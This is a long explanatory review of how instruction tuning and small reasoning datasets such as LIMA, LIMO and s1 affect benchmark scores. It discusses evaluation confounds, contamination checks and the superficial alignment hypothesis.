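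Studies of reinforcement learning have had the same problem with baselines. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5 base models on 500 questions from the MATH training set. Dropping the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, improved their results by about 60%. Researchers who used the template for the base model would have credited that improvement to their training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that, on problems a base model rarely solved, part of the gain from reinforcement learning came from finishing with a boxed answer. The share of the base model's attempts that lacked a final answer correlated with the gain at 0.26, so missing answers seem to explain only a modest part of it.

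The prompt also affects tuned models' scores. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the mathematics model deepseek-math-7b-rl solved 18.7% of GSM8K problems with the five-example prompt and 76.0% with the eight-example prompt.

### Practising for the test

GSM8K includes a training set, and tuning a model on it isn't cheating. The model never sees a test question, but it practises the same type of problem and the same answer format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and distinguish it from contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data.

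They evaluated 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before and after November 2023. From around then, developers had begun to mention adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmarks. To separate the effect of a model's date from that of its size and training time, the researchers fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

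Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then tuned every model on the same practice data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to nearly zero on both tests. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

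Two more experiments support their explanation. In the first, they tuned only the older models. The tuned copies gained an advantage over the originals much like the one newer models had shown, and further tuning of both groups removed it. In the second, they changed the test format. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag by the likelihood of each full answer, and newer models had no significant advantage on these tests until the researchers presented the questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. Scoring MMLU by full answers removed the newer models' advantage there. The newer models were evidently better at lettered multiple choice, but these results don't clearly show that they knew more.

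The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Tuning on 600,000 examples may have taught the older models real skills that the newer ones had already learnt in pretraining. If so, equal scores afterwards would show that tuning can make up for the newer models' advantage, but not that the advantage was only familiarity with the test. Tuning might also have held the newer models back. Llama 3 8B and a few others got worse at the standard learning rate, so the researchers used a tenth of it for those models. On MMLU, the newer models still had no significant advantage when the best rate was chosen for each of them.

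Comparisons of small datasets usually tune copies of a single base model, so differences in pretraining can't explain their results. But one dataset can still give its copy more practice on the benchmark's task than another does, as when the mixtures for Tulu contained GSM8K training problems. Researchers could check for this by training every copy further on the same task data and then comparing them again. If one dataset's lead disappeared, it probably came from practice that a developer could easily add to any other dataset. The dataset would still be useful to anyone who wanted a model for that task, but its lead wouldn't show that it helps with other kinds of reasoning.

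### New questions of the same kind

To detect contamination, Zhang and colleagues built GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. When other people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem from a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised the older test or that their developers had tuned them too closely to it. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the affected models hadn't simply memorised answers, since Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved half of the GSM1k problems.

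The size of the drop can depend on the prompt. Llama-3 8B scored 5.4 points lower on GSM1k when the prompt included five solved examples from GSM8K, but only 1.3 points lower when it included the eight other problems. Only the first drop is statistically significant, so testing with a single prompt can give a misleading estimate of contamination.

A model that has learnt GSM8K's format and type of problem will also do well on the new questions in GSM1k, so a high GSM1k score doesn't rule out practice for the test. The GSM1k check by Raghavendra and colleagues makes memorised test answers an unlikely explanation for their rising scores, but scores would also be expected to rise if the training examples taught that particular type of problem.

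### Narrow tests and high scores

Neither GSM8K nor MMLU tests whether a model can write a letter or calm an upset customer. There is no reason to expect that the 30 dialogues that improved LIMA's conversations would have changed its score on either benchmark. Preference scores are imperfect, but they at least measure something relevant to writing, advice and dialogue.

GSM8K and MMLU have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's largest model scored 96.8% on GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.4% and GPT-4o 96.1%. On zero-shot MMLU, where the models could reason before answering, their scores ranged from 88.3% to 88.7%. The differences on both benchmarks are within the margin of error.

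Base models have since come close to the same ceiling. *No Second Run* (November 2026) reports 92.8% on GSM8K for an open base model with 30 billion parameters, before any instruction tuning. Tuning could add at most 7.2 points, and two tuned copies scoring near 92.8% would have to differ by about 2 points for the gap to be significant. Raghavendra and colleagues found a 32-point gap on a 2024 model. A similar experiment on this model could find very little difference, even if the two datasets differed just as much in what they taught. Researchers now need harder tests, such as the AIME problems used for Olmo 3.

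### Lost or only hidden?

Tuning can lower exact-answer scores. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA 13B scored lower on GSM8K after tuning on some datasets than it had before. One explanation is forgetting, where training damages an ability the base model had. Another is that the model still has the ability but now answers in a form poorly suited to the test. For example, training on very short answers may lead a model to skip the intermediate steps that help it reach the right number.

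Developers' own chat models show similar losses. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, compared 18 base models with their instruct versions on 21 tasks, mostly classification and extracting answers from text, with solved examples in the prompt. The instruct version had the lower average in nine of the 18 pairs. The researchers then made models in between by blending the weights W:

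W(λ) = W(base) + λ · (W(instruct) − W(base))

The blend is the base model at λ = 0 and the instruct model at λ = 1. The table shows average benchmark scores for four of the models. The last column gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points, from the instruct model to the best blend.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best blend | λ of best blend | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
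| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

For all 18 models, some weakening of the tuning raised the benchmark average, but AlpacaEval win rates fell in all 17 cases measured. The researchers chose the best blend using the same scores they reported, which exaggerates the gains a little, but the pattern is too consistent to be an accident. A developer who looked only at these benchmarks would pick a blend with a lower win rate.

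İrsoy and colleagues suggest that instruct models may have forgotten knowledge or become too chatty for their answers to be extracted easily. Blending their weights with the base model's doesn't show which happened, because it would undo both effects. Much of the benchmark compares the likelihoods of the answer options, with no text to extract, so extraction errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But chat tuning can distort those likelihoods too.

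If a tuned copy falls from 50% to 20% on GSM8K, researchers can test more directly whether it has lost the skill. They can first read its answers and mark them by hand. They can then ask for worked solutions, or put a few in the prompt, and see whether the score recovers. They can also sample many answers to each question, since a model that often reaches the right number in one of its attempts hasn't lost the ability entirely. This test doesn't work for multiple choice, where repeated guessing would soon hit the right letter. Finally, they can tune the copy on a few dozen worked examples, which is enough to restore a format but probably not a lost skill.

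If the score recovers in any of these tests, that is good evidence that the model still has the ability and it was only hidden. A score that stays low is weaker evidence of forgetting, because a heavily tuned model may ignore the examples in its prompt. The case for forgetting is stronger when the loss persists under several prompts and scoring methods and also appears on other tests of the same ability.

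Scores can also fall because of the training method or its settings. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that supervised tuning on mathematics lowered performance on six general benchmarks, while reinforcement learning preserved it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B that a learning rate suited to one model can make another worse. A drop after one training run is therefore weak evidence against the dataset.

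### Checks before believing a gain

Most of these problems are cheap to check compared with the cost of training the models:

- Check the extraction by hand, separately for each model. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), researchers read 500 responses and found that their program had extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a language model to find the chosen letter, with pattern matching as a backup, and could score 99.9% of 102,048 responses. Both studies left unreadable responses out of the score. That is harmless when there are so few, but it would flatter a model that often failed to answer hard questions.
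- Test the base model and every tuned copy both zero-shot and few-shot, with the same examples and settings. A gain that appears only zero-shot is probably elicitation.
- Say whether the training data includes the benchmark's own training set, and search it for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A test with newly written questions is a useful second check.
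- Include a test of the same ability in a different format, and some tests of abilities that the data didn't target. The first shows whether the gain extends beyond the familiar format, and the others can reveal losses.
- If one dataset had more in-domain examples, give all the copies the same extra practice and compare them again.
- Choose a benchmark on which the base model, with a good prompt, still has plenty of room to improve.

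## Can about a thousand examples raise exact-answer scores too?

In early 2025, two research groups each tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about a thousand worked solutions. One group raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 23 percentage points and the other by 47. Both compared their results to LIMA's, but they scored answers against a key, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gains. The gain depends heavily on the model being tuned, though, and much larger datasets raise accuracy further.

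Both groups started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, although they sometimes call it a base or pretrained model. Their results therefore show what a thousand examples add to an instruction-tuned model, whereas LIMA started from LLaMA, which had only been pretrained.

### LIMO's 800 solutions

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and narrowed them down in four steps:

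1. They dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve within four attempts.
2. A stronger reasoning model tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept the 2,125 problems that it solved only one to three times.
3. Three reasoning models wrote solutions, including the long trace of working that such models produce before they answer. A program scored each solution for length (30% of the score), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%), connectives such as "therefore" (25%) and checking words such as "verify" (20%).
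4. They took the best solution to each problem and kept the 800 with the highest scores.

According to the project's code page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025), the original LIMO dataset had 817 examples, and an 800-example version came out in July 2025 with a new model and an updated paper. The scores below are for the newer version.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, built the other dataset, s1K, which has 1,000 examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after different kinds of tuning. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

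| Tested by | Tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye | None added | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| Ye | LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |
| Ye | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
| Ye | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| Muennighoff | None added | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Muennighoff | s1K | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Muennighoff | s1K, with forced extra thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

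Training on LIMO's 800 examples raised the model's GPQA score, even though all of them are mathematics problems. They can't have taught it much biology or chemistry, so they probably made it better at using what it already knew.

The comparisons with larger datasets are less convincing. The NuminaMath solutions are ordinary worked answers without a long trace, so that comparison changes the kind of solution as well as the number. The OpenThoughts result looks too low. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) independently reports 88.3% on MATH500 for a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the same data, while Ye and colleagues report 80.6% for a model over four times as large. Ye and colleagues' OpenThoughts model also scored 39.0% on a set of elementary problems, where the starting model scored 56.7%. Perhaps they trained it poorly,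 or their marking program missed some of its answers.

### s1 and the word "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and used a Gemini reasoning model to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, drawing from 50 subjects and favouring those with long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

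A technique called budget forcing also controls how long the tuned model thinks. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, recounts and finds three.

On AIME 2024, tuning raised the score from 8 questions out of 30 to 15, and budget forcing raised it to 17. Tuning accounts for seven of the nine extra questions, but this split understates the effect of longer thinking, because the examples also taught the model to write long traces. Extra computing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the starting model still scored lower than the tuned one when its answer to each question was the most common of up to 64 samples.

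The selection experiments compared s1K with other choices from the same pool. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K, in percentage points.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
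| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |

Training on random examples raised the MATH500 score 6.6 points above the starting model's 84.0%, which was most of the 9-point gain from carefully selected examples. Careful selection made a clearer difference on the harder AIME questions. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that training on the full pool offers no substantial gain over s1K, but the AIME interval is wide enough to include a 20-point advantage for the full pool.

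### A manner of working that changes the answer

LIMA's examples show a model how to address a user, while those in LIMO and s1K also show it how to break a problem up, try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. A model that writes out these steps can build on earlier ones and sometimes catch its own mistakes.

The solutions don't even have to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the answers in s1K as correct. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Olmo 3 7B on solutions with either right or wrong final answers. After 16 passes through the data, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, while the model trained on right ones scored 37.3% and 23.4%. The wrong solutions may come from harder problems, which could offset the harm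 from their errors. Still, the model evidently learns a way of working from these examples more than facts.

This makes style hard to separate from substance. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, scored the solutions only on length and the frequency of certain words, and trained models on solutions from five score bands. Models trained on higher-scoring solutions were more accurate on both AIME and MATH500. On chat prompts, such features might sway a judge without improving the answer, but here they go with more right answers, probably because words like "check" usually accompany actual checking.

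Trace length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes retraining Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on versions of the s1 data with short, random or long traces. Long traces gave the lowest average accuracy over three of the paper's tests, at 16.8%, compared with 18.0% for short traces and 18.2% for random ones.

### Thirty questions a year

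AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The standard error at 50% accuracy is 9.1 points, so two models' scores must differ by about 25 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

LIMO's 46.8-point gain is far above that threshold, while the 23.3-point gain from tuning on s1K falls just short. The s1K gain would still be significant in a question-by-question comparison if the tuned model failed at most one of the eight questions that the starting model had solved. The two extra questions solved with budget forcing could easily be chance. MATH500 gives firmer evidence, since its threshold is at most 6.2 points and LIMO gained 16.2 points there and s1K 8.6.

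The same model's score also varies between runs, because reasoning models usually pick each token with some randomness. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that even two averages of five runs can differ noticeably on AIME 2025. Scores also depend on test settings. The two groups' AIME 2024 scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning differ by 10 points, about half of s1K's gain.

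Hochlehnert and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging ten runs on each AIME test and using the same software for every model. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which is s1 with new traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 19.0% on AIME 2024, against 12.3% for its starting model, and both had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. Averaging ten runs cuts that noise to about one point, which is too small to explain the 6.7-point gain. The gain may still differ on another 30 questions, since every run used the same 30.

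Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so it can't have memorised the AIME 2025 questions in pretraining. On that exam, s1.1 scored 21.0%, up from 7.3% for its starting model, which is a larger gain than on the 2024 exam. The first version of LIMO scored 44.6%, according to GAIR-NLP. However, both datasets drew on older AIME problems, so the models had been trained on this type of question.

### The same examples on other models

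Ye and colleagues also tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on LIMO. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. That is probably the main reason, but the models also differ in their tuning before LIMO, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of pretraining.

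Model size also matters. Among Qwen2.5 models tuned on LIMO, AIME accuracy rose from 2.5% at 3 billion parameters, less than one question, to 68.3% at 72 billion. The s1 results show a similar pattern, with the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 gaining about 7 points on AIME 2024 and the original 32-billion-parameter s1 gaining 23. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer don't benefit consistently from long traces and do better with shorter ones, possibly because they know too little about the subject.

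So 800 examples were enough for one model but barely helped another with competition problems. We would expect this if the examples elicit an ability the model must already have. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, saying the s1 result reveals that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because some of the ability could have come from the instruction tuning that turned Qwen2.5 into an assistant.

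Later work on small reasoning datasets often has the same limitation. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports gains from a small synthetic dataset on three Qwen and Llama models, but all three had already been trained to reason.

### What larger datasets add

Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests include several models tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on datasets of very different sizes. All scores are average accuracies in per cent.

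| Tuned model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 | 48.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 46.9 |

Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 17,000 examples hardly changed the AIME scores, but the largest datasets raised them a lot. The million-example model did worse than its predecessor on MATH500 and on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers fitted the data too closely to the tests they reported.

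These datasets differ in content as well as size. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, the project behind the OpenThinker models, measured the effect of size more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on between 316 and 31,600 examples from each of several versions of their recipe for making reasoning data. Accuracy rose with size, more clearly in mathematics and code than in science. They then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples. In their own tests, the resulting model, OpenThinker3, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.7% and 38.7% for OpenThinker2. The two models' datasets are similar in size, so most of the improvement over OpenThinker2 must come from better data.

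The recipe came from more than 1,000 experiments, and some results contradict the usual advice about small datasets. With the number of examples fixed at 31,600, code questions from the two best sources gave an average accuracy of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for questions from 16 sources. Removing answers that seemed wrong didn't help, but choosing difficult questions or those that drew long responses did, which agrees with both LIMO and s1.

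Even LIMO's results don't clearly show a plateau. The model scored 57.5% on AIME 2024 with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800, and 69.6% with 2,000. Ye and colleagues emphasise the small step from 800 to 1,200, but the score with 2,000 examples is 6.3 points above LIMO's score with 800. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a real plateau and a steady rise would look much the same. Ye and colleagues also added the examples from best to worst by their own measure of quality.

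### Many passes over a few examples

Kopiczko and colleagues found a case in which less data was better. They trained three true base models on long reasoning traces. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, so a smaller dataset meant more passes. The scores are average accuracies, in per cent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

| Examples | Passes | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
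| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo with 128 passes over 400 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of a single pass over 51,200 examples. After the repeated passes, the model had memorised its training examples, which is normally a sign of overfitting.

Much of the gain apparently came from Olmo finishing more of its answers. After one pass, it completed 24% of them before running out of tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Dividing accuracy by these rates suggests that about 72% of the finished answers were right after one pass and 44% after 32, although the few it finished early on were probably to easier questions. Ending a long trace with an answer is partly a matter of format, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may elicit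 abilities more than it teaches them.

Using more examples in this experiment meant repeating each one fewer times, so the result doesn't show that extra examples are useless. In a separate test with mathematics data, the researchers kept the number of passes at 16 and raised the number of examples from 400 to 1,600. Olmo's average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5% when a good model had written the solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a weak one had. A developer with plenty of good examples and computing power should therefore use more of both.

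Training somewhat lowered Olmo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the drop was smaller with 200 examples repeated many times than with one pass through a larger set.

### Would a judge notice the improvement?

LIMO and s1 were tested mainly on mathematics and science, and neither paper's main results include a chat win rate, whereas LIMA omitted exact-answer benchmarks. A model trained to reason at length could easily get much better at AIME while its answers to ordinary requests stayed the same or became more tedious.

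*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes the 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1 and OpenThinker2 in a comparison on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has separate sets of technical and creative-writing prompts. A ranking of finished models can't isolate the effect of a dataset, which would require the same judge to compare each tuned model with the model it started from.

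Two other kinds of training, Dong and colleagues' extra mathematics and coding examples and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, raised mathematics scores sharply without raising the judge's scores. A test of a small reasoning dataset may well find a similar effect, with a large gain in accuracy that does little to raise a judge's scores for everyday chat.

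## Which results count for the superficial alignment hypothesis?

LIMO and s1 raised accuracy with about a thousand examples. The original case for the superficial alignment hypothesis lacked such evidence. Zhou and colleagues relied on preferences instead, and wrote that LIMA's ability to compete with the best models of 2023 after so little tuning "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

### From being liked to being capable

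Spelled out, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Raters often like LIMA's answers at least as much as those of heavily tuned assistants.
2. A model can only manage that if it has the knowledge and skills that good answers need.
3. A thousand examples are too few to teach that knowledge and those skills.
4. LIMA must therefore have acquired nearly all of them in pretraining.

In preference comparisons, LIMA lost to Claude and GPT-4 but clearly beat Alpaca 65B. The gap between judges' preferences and benchmark scores weakens the inference from being preferred to being capable. When Raghavendra and colleagues tested two copies of Llama-3 8B on school mathematics, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned copy on 84% of the questions, although that copy solved only about a third as many problems as the other. If a model can win without a skill, its wins don't show that it has the skill, so they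 aren't evidence that the skill came from pretraining.

In the 2023 Tulu experiments, win rates predicted MMLU ranks well across different base models, but not across different datasets on the same base model. LIMA's cleanest comparison is with Alpaca 65B, which has the same base model but different training data, so the win rate between them may be a poor guide to how they would rank on MMLU.

LIMA's win rates are some evidence that the model has knowledge, since a model with no knowledge of cooking could hardly write a usable recipe. But they don't show how much knowledge it has.

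The premise that a thousand examples can't teach much is stronger, though it needs rewording. If the base model needs two bits to encode each of LIMA's 750,000 tokens, which is a rough guess, the dataset contains about 1.5 million bits, or less than 200 kilobytes. That leaves little room for facts about the world. But Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why so little data can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In one of their toy models, a learner knows m possible rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls by log₂ m bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 rules, even if the example's label is only yes or no.

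A small instruction-tuning dataset works because the model already has the rules and only needs to learn which one applies. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example can show which answer the user wants. A thousand examples can therefore bring out a lot of knowledge the model already has, though they can't add much. That is enough to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, provided someone first shows that the model had the knowledge before tuning.

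*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum discussion, argues that the hypothesis implies a small dataset is sufficient, so the hypothesis is false if a small dataset is not sufficient. But that implication also requires models to learn style from few examples, and Gudibande and colleagues found that copying ChatGPT's use of lists took up to 150 million tokens. The sufficiency claim could therefore be false even if the origin and style claims were both true.

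The critic also counts LIMA's missing benchmark scores as evidence against it, which goes too far, since a missing test could have gone either way. The critic concedes that nobody has defined "sufficiently", and that the standard might be as low as responding safely 80% of the time. LIMA, whose training data included 13 harmful or toxic prompts with partial or full refusals, reached that level. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, so whether 13 examples were sufficient depends on the level of safety required.

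### What each outcome implies

The origin, style and sufficiency claims can come apart, so one result can support one of them and leave another untouched.

| Result of tuning | Origin claim | Style claim | Sufficiency claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate rises, benchmark stays flat | Fits | Fits | Supported for preferences, not for accuracy |
| Both rise after few examples | Fits, especially if the base model can do the task with a good prompt | Too narrow, unless "style" includes a way of working | Supported for that task and that score |
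| Benchmark keeps rising with many examples | Undecided | In trouble once format errors have gone | Fails for the higher scores |

LLaMA 13B tuned on Open Assistant is an example of the first row, with a high win rate but almost unchanged MMLU and GSM8K scores. We would expect this result if tuning changed the model's manner but not its knowledge. It is weak support for the hypothesis, though, because tuning on conversations that weren't seriously meant to teach mathematics can't show that tuning is unable to teach it. The result also doesn't show that the dataset was sufficient for mathematics, since the tuned model still failed 85% of the GSM8K problems.

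LIMO's accuracy gains support the sufficiency claim for competition mathematics, at least on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They are weaker evidence for the origin claim, because that model had already been instruction-tuned. The style claim has to be read broadly to cover them, because the long reasoning traces change which answers the model gets right.

A benchmark score that keeps rising with more training examples, as Llama-3 8B's did on GSM8K, is the hardest result to interpret, because the extra examples may have taught the model something new or may have made an existing ability more reliable.

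Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that no benchmark gain can settle this alone, however large it is. They call tuning elicitation if it makes the model more likely to do things it could already do within a realistic number of attempts, and creation if it brings new things within reach. Their mathematics shows how large a gain from elicitation can be. Suppose reinforcement learning gives each answer y a reward R and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities p₀, with a penalty of strength β. The best new probabilities are then

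q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes them add up to one. Take a question that the base model answers correctly 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let β be 0.2. Right answers gain a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. A benchmark would register a huge improvement, yet every answer the new model gives was already available from the base model.

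### Critics of the hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Their main evidence is that reasoning errors keep falling long after format errors have gone, which is a good argument against the style claim. They also take this result as a sign that models don't learn all their capabilities in pretraining, because a tuned model can improve its reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". But learning to apply an ability more effectively is elicitation, which the origin claim allows. They also find that the base model that is better at a task stays better as the tuning data grows, which supports the origin claim.

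They tested the claim about knowledge separately, using 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. Each event came with a direct question and a two-step one, such as naming the father of the artist who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Before any training on the news, the model correctly answered 8% of the direct questions and 12% of the two-step ones. A copy tuned on older multihop questions correctly answered 32% and 27%. The tuning data contained nothing about the events, so the higher scores must reflect better guessing, better use of what the model already knew, or answers in a more suitable form.

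Raghavendra and colleagues then supplied the news, either through further tuning or in the prompt, and reported that the tuned model learnt and used it better than the base model. This refutes their own strong version of the hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining. It is only weak evidence against the original wording, "almost entirely", because a hundred news items add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

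*Tulu 3*'s first author, Nathan Lambert, accepts much of the origin claim but rejects the rest. His 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team then spends the season improving the aerodynamics, and can gain more from that than from a new chassis. For example, he says his group raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

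Lambert thinks LIMA gets some important intuitions right "for the wrong reasons". He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model a lot and raise its scores on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. But those gains don't always carry over to harder abilities, and he says this is why Meta would not train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. He also thinks "superficial" is the wrong word for training that gets a base model to write out a chain of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests. In later course slides, he describes the hypothesis as the strong version of an early view that tuning is "just style transfer", and rejects it, citing how far tuning has advanced since.

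That progress counts against the style claim, but not against the origin claim, on which Lambert's theory depends. He discusses the obvious counterexample, the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2, which kept improving a model with up to 14.3 million examples. He answers that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now does much better. He accepts that tuning can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and usually safer to assume that it appeared in pretraining. That may be a good rule for a developer, but it can't test the hypothesis because it assumes what the hypothesis claims.

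### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model's transformer layers turn the text so far into a vector h, and a final matrix W turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze everything in a base model except W, then trained a correction to W to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the finished chat model. They define whatever this recovers as superficial knowledge, reasoning that the correction can change which token the model picks but not how it processes the text.

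They applied this to Llama-2, with Meta's chat versions as the target. The GSM column gives accuracy on GSM8K, and the TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative. Lower toxicity scores are better.

| Model | GSM accuracy (%) | Toxicity score | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 0.77 | 34 |
| 7B with URIAL's prompt | 4.9 | 0.00 | 41 |
| 7B tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 0.86 | 42 |
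| 7B with new output layer | 14.0 | 0.00 | 66 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 0.00 | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 0.85 | 23 |
| 13B with URIAL's prompt | 17.7 | 0.00 | 50 |
| 13B tuned on LIMA | 11.4 | 0.91 | 51 |
| 13B with new output layer | 22.6 | 0.00 | 55 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 0.00 | 71 |

The new output layer removed all the measured toxicity and, in a separate safety test, all the harmful answers. Across the two model sizes, it recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up much, but not all, of what tuning adds.

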